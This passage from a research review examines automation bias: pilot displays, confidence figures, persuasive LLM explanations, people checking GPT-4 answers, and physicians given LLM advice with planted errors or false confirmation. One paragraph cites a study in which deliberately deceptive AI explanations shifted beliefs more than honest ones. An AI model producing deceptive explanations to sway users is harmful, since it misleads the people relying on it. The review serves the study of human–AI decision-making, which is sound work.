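which is worse than the 30% without an aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time just to break even.

Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information did the most harm when it came from the command display or when the icing condition was unfamiliar. They suggest status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The result fits the 2010 review of complacency and bias, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite for the broader finding that automation bias increases when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting the person's own analysis. A status display can still be wrong, but the pilot has to think about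 what the information implies and may notice that it doesn't fit the situation.

### Where "30 to 60%" comes from

According to an often repeated figure from the National Academies committee, people are "much more likely (30–60%)" to make errors when an AI system is wrong than when they receive no advice. This could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. For someone who errs in 10% of cases without advice, a relative increase of 30 to 60% would raise the error rate to 13–16%, while an increase of 30 to 60 percentage points would raise it to 40–70%.

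The committee cites three studies, and two of them show that the figure must mean percentage points, because the increases they found, measured in points, almost exactly match the ends of the range. In the flight-planning experiment, one of ten sketchers chose the bad route, compared with four of ten pilots who received it as an automatic suggestion, a rise of 30 points and a fourfold increase in risk. In the icing experiment, stalls rose from 30% to 89%, which is 59 points and a threefold increase.

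The third study, Olson and Sarter's (1999) *Informed Consent in Distributed Cognitive Systems*, examined whether pilots noticed conflicts in actions that an automated system proposed. It varied the type of conflict, the time pressure and the display, among other things, but none of these compares having advice with having none, so the study does not seem to supply a comparable number. *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, a later article on this line of work, describes 30 pilots who each flew eight descents and often failed to detect such conflicts, especially under time pressure. This is good evidence that people approve bad proposals, but it cannot show how many errors they would have made without the proposals.

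The evidence for the lower end of the range is statistically weak. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for the choice of route in the third case. With only ten pilots in each group, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the display had no effect (Fisher's exact test). A 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 8 percentage points fewer errors to 60 more. The computer also calculated the time and fuel for the sketchers' routes, so they had some help too. The stall figures show a much larger gap, but only nine pilots flew without an aid.

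The effect varies across experiments. It was 50 percentage points in the simulated engine fire but only 14 to 18 in the trial of physicians using a language model. A loss of tens of points is therefore plausible when advice is wrong, but there is no reason to expect a loss of 30 to 60 in a new setting.

The figure also covers only cases in which the advice is wrong, so it does not show whether an AI is worth having overall.

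### Markers that draw the eye

Some displays only mark a place to look, without recommending anything. Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display Signaling in Augmented Reality*, studied this with 16 military personnel who piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets in the terrain below. The display cued some of the targets. The researchers varied whether the cues were right all the time or 75% of the time, and how realistic the terrain looked.

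The National Academies committee summarises this experiment and an earlier one by the same group. It reports that people became more likely to choose a cued target even when it was the wrong one, and more likely to miss targets without a cue. These correspond to commission and omission errors, and the same marker can cause both.

In her dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) found that cues helped people detect expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. People noticed an unexpected target near a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable.

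Better cues can therefore lead people to miss more of the targets that the cues don't mark. Suppose an airport scanner marks guns almost perfectly but cannot detect some new kind of weapon. Its record with guns gives an inspector good reason to trust the marks, but not to assume that the rest of the bag is safe. If the inspector searches less as the gun detection improves, the scanner could catch more guns while the inspector misses more of the other weapons. A test that uses only the expected targets would show the improvement but not the additional misses.

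*Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) extended this research to augmented-reality headsets, testing 56 people who searched a scene with cues, some of them wrong. Its title describes the same mix of benefit and risk. Markers don't always narrow the search, as the chest X-ray experiment with simulated AI boxes showed, so designers need to test how their own markers affect people's search of the unmarked parts of the image.

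### Confidence figures

A display could warn people about weak advice by showing how confident the system is, but only if people can interpret the figure. A number may look like a probability without being one, as with AI scores in mammography. Even when the number is a probability, it takes effort for people to combine it with their own judgement.

In a 1994 experiment described by the National Academies committee, Endsley and Kiris showed people a system's confidence as a percentage, a bar, a ranking, or a category such as high, medium or low. The advice did not significantly improve people's performance, even among novices. Most of the formats slowed decisions, but categories made them slightly faster than when the system gave no information. The committee also cites a 1990 study by Selcon, in which people took significantly longer to decide when a system gave several options similar confidence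 levels.

Slower decisions are not necessarily worse. If two options are equally good, a display that shows this may lead a person to examine them more carefully. But in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the extra time did not bring a significant improvement.

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* describes a later icing experiment with more encouraging results. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw its confidence continually updated. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working.

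People can use an aid's overall reliability to decide how often to follow it, but not when. Suppose an aid is right in 90% of clear cases and 50% of unclear ones, with equal numbers of each, while a person is right 60% of the time in both. Someone who knows only the aid's 70% average should always follow it, and will be right 70% of the time. If the display distinguishes the two kinds of case, the person can follow the aid in clear cases and their own judgement in unclear ones, and will be right 75% of the time. In Guo and colleagues' terms, such a display reduces discrimination loss.

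The gain disappears if the system reports confidence that is just as high when it is wrong as when it is right. In the example, showing 90% for every case would hide which advice is less reliable and make the bad advice look better supported than it is.

### Explanations that argue for an answer

Language models can write a fluent argument for any prediction. Because good writing can make a weak case sound strong, readers may not be able to spot a wrong prediction by its reasoning.

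Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this on 320 online participants. Half predicted whether a student would pass a class, and half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income. Each participant saw a table of facts about the individual and a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases depending on the task and the prompt. One group saw no explanation of the prediction. The other groups saw one that the model had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone made 20 judgements and learned after each one whether they had been right.

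The researchers had predicted that more persuasion would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reliance did, but it did not rise steadily with persuasion. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The somewhat persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and reliance fell back with the extreme style, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Having an explanation at all seems to have mattered more than how persuasive it was.

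Marusich and colleagues separated the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones to see why relying more on a mostly accurate AI did not help. When people saw only the AI's prediction, they followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more, so people became worse at telling them apart.

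This can leave average accuracy unchanged. If an AI is right 70% of the time, following its right predictions 3 percentage points more often adds 2.1 correct answers per 100 (0.7 × 3), and following its wrong predictions 7 points more often removes 2.1 (0.3 × 7). Overall reliance rises by 4.2 points but accuracy stays the same, so someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations had no effect.

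The comparison between right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The study does address one weakness of earlier studies, in which people rarely learned whether they had been right. Its participants received that feedback after every judgement, and the explanations still did not improve their decisions.

People shown extremely persuasive explanations also took significantly longer to respond, although their response times varied a great deal. Timing started only after the explanation had finished appearing word by word, so the measured delay leaves out much of the time spent reading, which would also count against a deadline.

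The explanations in this experiment were sincere, in that they supported the answer the model had given. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones. They also cite their own earlier work with other kinds of AI, in which showing the system's uncertainty improved decisions but adding an explanation to its prediction did not. That difference would make sense if knowing which predictions to trust helps people more than being given reasons to trust all of them.

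### Several routes instead of one

Showing several options may keep people from overlooking the alternatives to a single recommendation. In 2021, Friesen and colleagues compared two kinds of display for planning helicopter routes. According to the National Academies committee, pilots who received a specific flight path tended to follow it even when other paths would have saved fuel and time. Pilots were more likely to choose the best route when the display instead showed the constraints and several possible paths.

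Layton and colleagues had suggested something similar in 1994, with the computer finding the best route on each side of a storm and the pilot choosing between them. To choose, the pilot would have to look at the weather around both routes, and might then consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The computer would still do the tedious search that the sketchers did badly.

In their own results, though, nearly all the pilots with automatic suggestions in the third case had worked out an alternative, and four still chose the bad route. Having two routes on the screen will not help someone who rejects one over a single flaw and never examines the other. Showing the same risks side by side for each route would address this more directly. Layton and colleagues also warn that people may fixate on the computer's options and miss a better one outside them. As a further protection, they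 suggest that the computer warn about routes that pass too close to a developing storm, or not propose them at all.

Comparing options also takes time. The committee reports which routes pilots chose in Friesen and colleagues' study, but not how quickly they chose them. Selcon's finding suggests the delay will be worst when the options look about equally good. Bragg and colleagues accept that a command display may be preferable when a pilot has to respond at once, for example to a stall, even though it will sometimes command the wrong action. They prefer a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. These criteria can conflict in an emergency that leaves little time and would make a wrong action disastrous.

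A rough calculation can help in choosing whether to show one recommendation or several. Suppose an AI's single recommendation is wrong in 10% of cases, and showing several options would cut the person's error rate in those cases by 30 percentage points. That prevents 3 errors per 100 cases. The extra options are worth showing only if they cause fewer than 3 new errors per 100, counting both the harm from delay and the cases where people abandon a correct first option. The delay may do no harm at a desk with an hour to spare, but in a cockpit a few seconds could do more harm than the extra options prevent. The better the AI's recommendations are, the fewer errors the extra options can prevent.

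None of these experiments can provide figures that apply directly to a real workplace. Simulators let researchers create dangerous errors safely and repeat them exactly, but they also make errors common. The icing aids were wrong 30% of the time, and one of the four flight-planning cases contained a bad suggestion. Simulators may understate the problem if people are less watchful with a system that fails once a year, as Yeh's results on cue reliability suggest, or overstate it if people check more carefully when lives are at stake. Accident reports provide some evidence about displays under real danger, but they lack a comparison group.

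The flight-planning experiment is also a poor guide to decisions under time pressure. Each session lasted three hours, and training took about half of that. The pilots therefore had up to 90 minutes to make four decisions, and they were not flying an aircraft at the same time.

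## Experiments in which people check an answer the AI has given

The pilots in the display experiments could find most of the information they needed on the screen. Someone who gets a legal or medical answer from a language model usually has to check it elsewhere, so the result depends on where they look and how they interpret what they find.

### Twenty minutes of research

The most direct test of the National Academies committee's anchoring account is the fact-checking experiment in *Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and six colleagues. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and was about contract law, evidence law, surgery or the artificial language Lojban.

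Participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer, with its reasoning, from a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, knowing only that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They moved the slider again, did about 20 minutes of online research without generative AI, and moved it one last time. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions (75%) correctly.

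Participants who saw only GPT-4's answer got 74% of the questions right. If they had accepted every answer, they would have scored 75% and saved about 16 hours of research.

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. The published estimates allow a rough calculation of how much confidence changed between the first slider setting and the last. Let r be the average rise in the log odds of GPT-4's answer when it was right, and w the rise when it was wrong. For people who saw only the answer,

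0.75r − 0.25w = 1.17 (the average gain for the correct answer)

r − w = 0.72

so r is about 1.98 and w about 1.26. The odds that people gave GPT-4's answer therefore grew about sevenfold when it was right and three-and-a-half-fold when it was wrong. Someone who started out undecided would end up 88% confident in a right answer and 78% confident in a wrong one.

An undecided person who did no research and knew only GPT-4's record would be 75% confident in its right and wrong answers alike. Doing research helped people tell the two apart by making them surer of the right answers, but it did not make them doubt the wrong ones.

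### Biased search or reasonable trust?

Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found something that supported any part of GPT-4's answer. Some participants' explanations fit this. One who had become more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another checked several points, found that they agreed with the AI, and took this as a sign that its answer was right.

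One of the Lojban questions shows how easily this can happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and the two options differed by a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4's answer also translated the words that both options shared. A participant who looked those up might well find that the translations were correct, but this would be no evidence for either option.

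A person whose research gets nowhere has good reason to stay with a source that is usually right. One participant, who could not make sense of a legal question, leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". This explains why people kept their confidence, but not why it grew. Failing to find a contradiction should raise confidence only if the search would probably have found one if the answer were wrong, and a lay person searching on surgery or the law of evidence would often miss it.

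Some of the growth may have been people's confidence rising to match GPT-4's record. If right and wrong answers seemed equally convincing on first reading, the published estimates imply that an initially undecided person was about 69% confident in the answer before the research began, a little below the 75% that the record justified. Even so, good research should have lowered confidence in the wrong answers below 69%.

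The web pages that participants found may also have been misleading. GPT-4 learned from much the same kind of text, so it may have gone wrong on questions where the web tends to mislead. On those questions, even participants who searched impartially would find more support for the wrong answer. If they took the web pages as independent confirmation of GPT-4's answer, they would be counting the same evidence twice.

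To tell these explanations apart, researchers need people who look into the same questions without seeing the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues recruited ten such people, according to the extended version of *Confirmation bias*. They got 73% right, almost the same as the people who saw GPT-4's answers. But the researchers did not assign them at random, and with only ten people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 82%. GPT-4's answers could have raised or lowered accuracy by several points, and this comparison would be too imprecise to detect it.

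The spread of the ten scores is more suggestive than their average. Two people scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%, worse than nearly all of them. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have pulled participants' scores towards GPT-4's, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. A proper test would randomly assign people to see GPT-4's answers or not, then compare their answers to the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong.

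Haste is unlikely to be the cause. The last 39 participants were allowed to research for longer than 20 minutes, but few did. They also earned $17.50 per question plus a $15 bonus for each correct answer, yet their confidence in wrong answers rose. Twenty minutes may be too short for a lay person to understand a point of surgery, but these participants had far more time than most users of an AI adviser would spend checking an answer.

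### Help with checking

Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written for each answer to help them check it. This guidance did not help, and people who had it got 73% right. In the first wave of 67 participants, they did slightly but significantly worse than people without it (72% against 74%), and in the second wave there was no clear difference.

Much of the guidance was poor. Specialists judged that only 39% of the research questions for the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, 55% were. In the Lojban example, two of the six questions were about wording that both options shared. A model that has misinterpreted a problem may also be bad at suggesting where its mistake lies.

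People who had the guidance also gained less confidence in GPT-4's right answers than people without it, but just as much in its wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the extra questions divided people's attention, or that some people worked through them mechanically instead of thinking about the answer.

People can also check an answer by questioning the model that gave it. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues later examined the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had taken an average of 4.5 turns in the conversation, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People who asked the model nothing did best on these questions.

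Hard questions lead to longer conversations, so this does not show that questioning the model does harm. It does suggest a simpler explanation for the original success, that people gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. As long as the person knows some things the model does not, this strategy can do better than either would alone without anyone catching an error, but the gain shrinks as models learn more.

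Recchia and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment in which 192 online participants questioned GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on four problems each. They spent a median of about seven minutes per problem. Each participant's set included one problem that the model had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases. In 20 of the 72, the model supported the right answer this time, and in 40 the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Questioning can therefore expose errors, but it would work much less well on a model whose wrong answers are consistent.

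Half of these participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, a remedy for confirmation bias that goes back to psychological research in the 1980s. This made them more cautious, and their odds on the model's original answer grew about threefold, compared with fivefold for the others. They were also right more often when that answer was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and overall accuracy (73% against 69%) did not differ significantly. The confidence of people who had read both arguments matched their accuracy less well, probably because the model was usually right and they doubted it more.

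### Physicians and planted errors

Physicians can check a diagnosis against their own knowledge, which lay people mostly cannot do with a surgical answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the randomised trial that Amoei and colleagues cite. It ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had received 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate an AI's output critically.

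The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or about 12 minutes each. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

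Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations containing errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference for first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points.

Both differences probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the averages seem to cover all six cases and only three contained errors. If the correct recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole loss comes from those three cases and is about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis.

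The trial compares wrong advice with right advice, though, and no group worked without AI. Part of the gap therefore exists because good recommendations helped the other group. The trial doesn't show how much worse the physicians given wrong advice did than they would have done alone. The scores also don't show whether those physicians looked for contrary evidence and discounted it or never looked.

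### Judging first

One remedy, which Pesapane recommends to his trainees, is to make your own judgement before seeing the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in two experiments, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants read about a crime, along with witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence, and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. They also saw a fictitious AI system's rating of the probability of guilt as high or low, and could confirm or change that rating. The rating contradicted the witnesses in a third of the cases, and nobody told the participants how accurate the system was.

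One group gave their own judgement and then saw the AI's rating. The other group saw the rating first, then gave their judgement on a separate screen. The first experiment had 150 participants in Spain and three cases, and the second had 260 Spanish speakers from various countries and nine cases.

| Participants who judged correctly | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, AI wrong: own judgement | 66% | 37% |
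| Experiment 1, AI wrong: response to the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |
| Experiment 1, AI right: own judgement, both cases correct | 35% | 63% |
| Experiment 2, AI wrong: response to the AI's rating, all three cases correct | 31% | 30% |

People who judged first did much better (first row), but most of that benefit disappeared once they saw the wrong rating (second row). Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the rating and 32 were right afterwards. At least 17 people therefore gave up a correct judgement, which makes these cases negative consultations.

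Only ten of the 74 adopted the AI's rating. The other 32 who got the case wrong chose "medium", which Agudo and colleagues count as inaccurate. Choosing "medium" is not an obvious mistake for someone who doesn't know how reliable the system is. It is harder to defend in the second experiment, where the researchers had removed the ambiguous witness statements.

In that experiment, people gave their own judgement of the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating averaged 18, and people who judged after seeing it averaged 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. Wrong ratings moved people's judgements by about 10 points, while right ones moved them by 2 to 4 points, a shift that could be due to chance. Yet the two groups did equally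 badly in the step where they responded to a wrong rating.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer therefore protected people's first judgement but not their final decision. Agudo and colleagues suggest leaving the person's judgement unchanged, using the AI as a second opinion, and passing disagreements to another person or a committee. This amounts to parallel checking and needs more staff.

Two experiments from 2019 gave different results. Green and Chen asked people to estimate the risk that defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. People who judged first and then saw an algorithm's estimate were more accurate than those who saw the estimate first or not at all. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would reoffend, then showed them a program's prediction and told them it was 68% accurate. People changed their prediction in only a minority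 of cases. Judging first can evidently make people keep their own answer, which helps when the advice is wrong but also leads them to reject good advice.

The remedy also depends on the person being able to judge the question reasonably well alone. Recchia and colleagues' participants all committed to an estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer, but they still became more confident in its errors. Without help they did little better than chance on such questions, so their first estimates gave them no strong reason to reject its answers.

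### What it costs to wait

Judging a case before consulting the AI takes time. In the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, against 631 for those who consulted the AI from the start. This difference could be due to chance. But six of the 43 physicians in the answer-first group sometimes departed from the procedure, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Without those six, the group's average was 723 seconds, which is 92 seconds (about 15%) longer than the other group's, a statistically significant difference. In a one-hour session, physicians in the answer-first group completed an average of 3.4 cases, and those in the other group completed 4.

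The trial also recorded how physicians used the AI's advice after giving their own answers. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps went up in 52 cases and down in 12. With a less accurate AI, the ratio of gains to losses would probably have been worse.

A system can also delay its advice to give the person time to think. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the answer-first group had to wait for the advice and write down an answer, so the effect of waiting alone can't be determined from the results. A fixed delay takes as much time on easy cases as on hard ones, and people can spend it doing nothing.

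### Making people think

Delaying the advice and asking for a judgement first are both cognitive forcing functions, design features that interrupt quick acceptance and make a person think before continuing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

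Much of the later work on AI follows a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. They asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it with something similar that contained less. As Agudo and colleagues describe it, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who decided before seeing it did better and followed it less often than people who saw it first. No group avoided the AI's errors completely. The designs that most reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome, according to Ghosh and colleagues.

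This dislike matters because people who find a procedure annoying may look for ways around it, but not everyone shares it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, 98% of the physicians who had to answer first said they enjoyed working with the system, about the same as in the other group. These physicians had volunteered for a study of AI, and most already used it, so staff who have no choice may be less patient.

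Later tests of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the ones who most need the help. The paper also cites better results from a gentler approach, in which the AI phrases its assessment as a question. This improved people's ability to tell good claims from bad ones more than explanations did.

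What people have to think about also seems to matter. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before they reviewed the draft. In one set of questions, they had to identify what the plan took for granted, and in another, how the result would change if a key step were different.

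The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Giving people both sets of questions did not add to the benefit and may have reduced it. Yet participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the designs by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one.

All of these remedies require extra thought on every case, including the many in which the AI is right. Another approach is to tell people which answers are worth that effort. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians with training in AI. The physicians assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's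 accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating averaged the assessments of three language models from different families.

Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They received the overall accuracy figure and the traffic lights together, so the trial cannot show which helped. The traffic lights seem the more likely cause, because only they indicated which recommendations to doubt. But the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than errors they would also have made. If all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the traffic light would wrongly reassure the physician.

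## Experiments in which the AI confirms a person's mistake

Three AI models that share an error can wrongly reassure a physician. A single AI can do the same if it happens to make the same mistake as the physician, which is called false confirmation. This is hard to notice because the physician and the AI agree, so nobody has an obvious reason to look again. Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer does not prevent it, since the AI can only confirm an opinion the person already has.

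### Eleven physicians and ten children

In the doctoral thesis *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke (2025) reports an experiment in which 11 physicians each diagnosed ten children who might have recurrent ear infections. The physicians first ranked seven risk factors, such as heredity and breastfeeding, and made a diagnosis. Then they saw the AI's answer, followed by an explanation of which factors had counted most in it. They could change their diagnosis at each step, and they explained their reasoning aloud. By design, the AI was wrong about four of the ten children.

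| Before seeing the AI's answer | Cases | Changed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right, AI right | 35 | 0 |
| Physician wrong, AI right | 31 | 9 |
| Physician right, AI wrong | 20 | 6 |
| Physician wrong, AI wrong (false confirmation) | 24 | 0 |

When the AI disagreed with them, the physicians switched to its answer about as often when it was wrong (30%) as when it was right (29%). The explanations helped a little. After reading them, physicians switched in 9 of the 23 cases where they still disagreed with a correct AI, and in 4 of the 15 where they still disagreed with a wrong one. Overall accuracy rose from 50% unaided to 53% with the AI's answer and 57% with the explanation. For the four children whose cases the AI got wrong, accuracy fell from 45% to 32% and then 25%.

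When the AI agreed with them, the physicians almost never reconsidered, even after the explanation, and they kept 23 of the 24 confirmed mistakes to the end. The interviews suggest that disagreement made physicians go back over the risk factors, though some still kept their answer without much argument ("I can't see a reason to change my decision"). When the AI agreed, they seem to have overlooked the possibility that it was also wrong, which Rosenbacke calls confirmation bias.

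But they also kept nearly all of the diagnoses that the AI had rightly confirmed, and it is usually sensible to keep an answer that a second source supports. Whether they were biased depends on how confident they became. The physicians were right in half of all cases on their own and in 35 of 59 (59%) where the AI agreed with them, so agreement justified a modest rise in confidence. Rosenbacke reports that confidence rose, but the interviews don't show whether it rose too far.

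He also writes that false confirmation accounted for two-thirds of all errors, a figure that later papers have repeated, but his own counts suggest about half. The physicians ended with 47 wrong diagnoses, and the AI had confirmed 23 of these from the start. In most of the others, the physician had either given up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one or kept a wrong diagnosis although the AI was right. The two-thirds figure seems to include six cases in which the AI first persuaded a physician of the wrong diagnosis and then kept agreeing with it.

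How often the AI confirmed a physician's mistake depended more on the experiment's design than on the physicians. If physicians are wrong in 50% of cases and the AI in 40%, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 20% of cases, or 22 out of 110. The experiment produced 24 such cases. A more accurate AI would have confirmed far fewer mistakes.

Rosenbacke then reanalysed 4,512 diagnoses of possible melanoma that Chanda and colleagues had collected from 109 clinicians. Unaided, the clinicians were right 66.3% of the time, while the AI was right 80.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 6.6% of cases. Rosenbacke found that both were wrong in 6.7%, though he gives 9% elsewhere in the thesis. So in these data, too, false confirmation was about as common as expected by chance.

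The clinicians had also rated their trust in each piece of advice from 1 to 10. When the AI agreed with them and they trusted its advice highly, they changed 2.3% of their wrong diagnoses and 0.6% of their right ones. When it agreed with them but they had little trust in its advice, they changed 50% of the wrong ones and 40.5% of the right ones. The low-trust cases were harder, so some of these changes reflect ordinary uncertainty. Still, general distrust does not look like a good remedy for false confirmation, because clinicians with little trust in the advice abandoned correct diagnoses almost as often as mistaken ones.

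The problem matters for a proposal to use AI for second opinions in medicine. Kempt and Nagel would call in another physician only when the AI clearly disagrees with the first one. Jongsma and Sand would call one in whether or not it disagrees. In *AI and XAI second opinion* (2024), Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues argue that the choice depends on how often the AI confirms a mistake and how much harm that does. In the ear-infection experiment, Kempt and Nagel's rule would have sent 51 of the 110 cases to another physician, but none of the 24 in which the AI had confirmed a mistake. Jongsma and Sand's rule would have caught some of those 24, but another physician would have had to review all 110 cases.

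### Advice that fits what people already think

False confirmation does more harm if people trust advice more because it agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, tested this on mental health professionals and psychology students. Participants read descriptions of patients, and a mock AI system gave them assessments and triage recommendations (how urgently a patient needs care). They trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their own initial diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't match their diagnosis.

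Bashkirova and Krpan interpret this as confirmation bias, but some of it would appear without any bias. Accepting a recommendation that matches your own answer requires no change of mind, so acceptance is bound to be higher. Extra trust can also be reasonable, because people who think their judgement is usually right have some reason to think better of an adviser who agrees with them. Trust becomes excessive when people treat agreement as proof or count shared evidence twice.

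The results are evidence that professionals don't simply obey whatever the AI recommends. Bashkirova and Krpan suggest that professionals may therefore be able to correct a faulty system. They could do so when their own view is right, but the same scepticism would lead them to reject the AI's correction when they are wrong.

People can also favour advice that fits a belief about a group. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people in the Netherlands followed a prediction more readily when it matched a group stereotype. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, so this bias is not specific to AI. The researchers did not find the same pattern among civil servants, whom they tested soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. They suspect the scandal had made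 officials more alert.

With chatbots, the effect of agreement may depend on the quality of the answer. Li, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Improving Quality or Catering to Users?*, found that answers matching people's expectations took less mental effort. These answers also raised trust when the information was of low quality but lowered it when the quality was high. If that holds up, agreement is most persuasive when the answer is poor, which is when false confirmation would do the most harm.

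Conversation with an AI could also reduce confirmation bias, by bringing in evidence the person would not have looked for. In *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions*, Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues (2025) measured whether people favoured information that fitted their beliefs, both for individual snippets and for their belief as a whole. In their preliminary results, the bias was strong at the level of the whole belief, and neither interacting with the AI nor guidance on how to prompt it made a significant difference. The AI alone identified credible information better than the human groups did, so people had useful help available but did not become detectably less biased. These results do not rule out a modest effect in either direction.

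### Counting tumour cells

One experiment has measured false confirmation in experts doing a routine task under time pressure. Its results appear in several papers, so the papers are not independent evidence. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports how many correct judgements people gave up after wrong advice. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) tests for confirmation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) adds an analysis of anchoring.

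The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. Just over half had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests of a tumour can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Counting every cell takes too long, so pathologists usually judge the percentage by eye, and their estimates vary a lot.

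Each participant judged 20 images unaided and, at least two weeks later, judged the same 20 with an AI's estimate. The estimates came from a real AI that marked individual cells on the image. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others, some of which came from collections unlike its training data. The screen also showed one example of a cell the AI had classified as tumour and one it had classified as normal.

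In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers chose ten seconds because that was the average time of the fastest person in a pilot test. A bar changed colour during the countdown, and the image blurred once three-quarters of the time had passed. Participants could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended.

| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | Countdown |
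|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With the AI's estimate | 11.7 | 12.2 |

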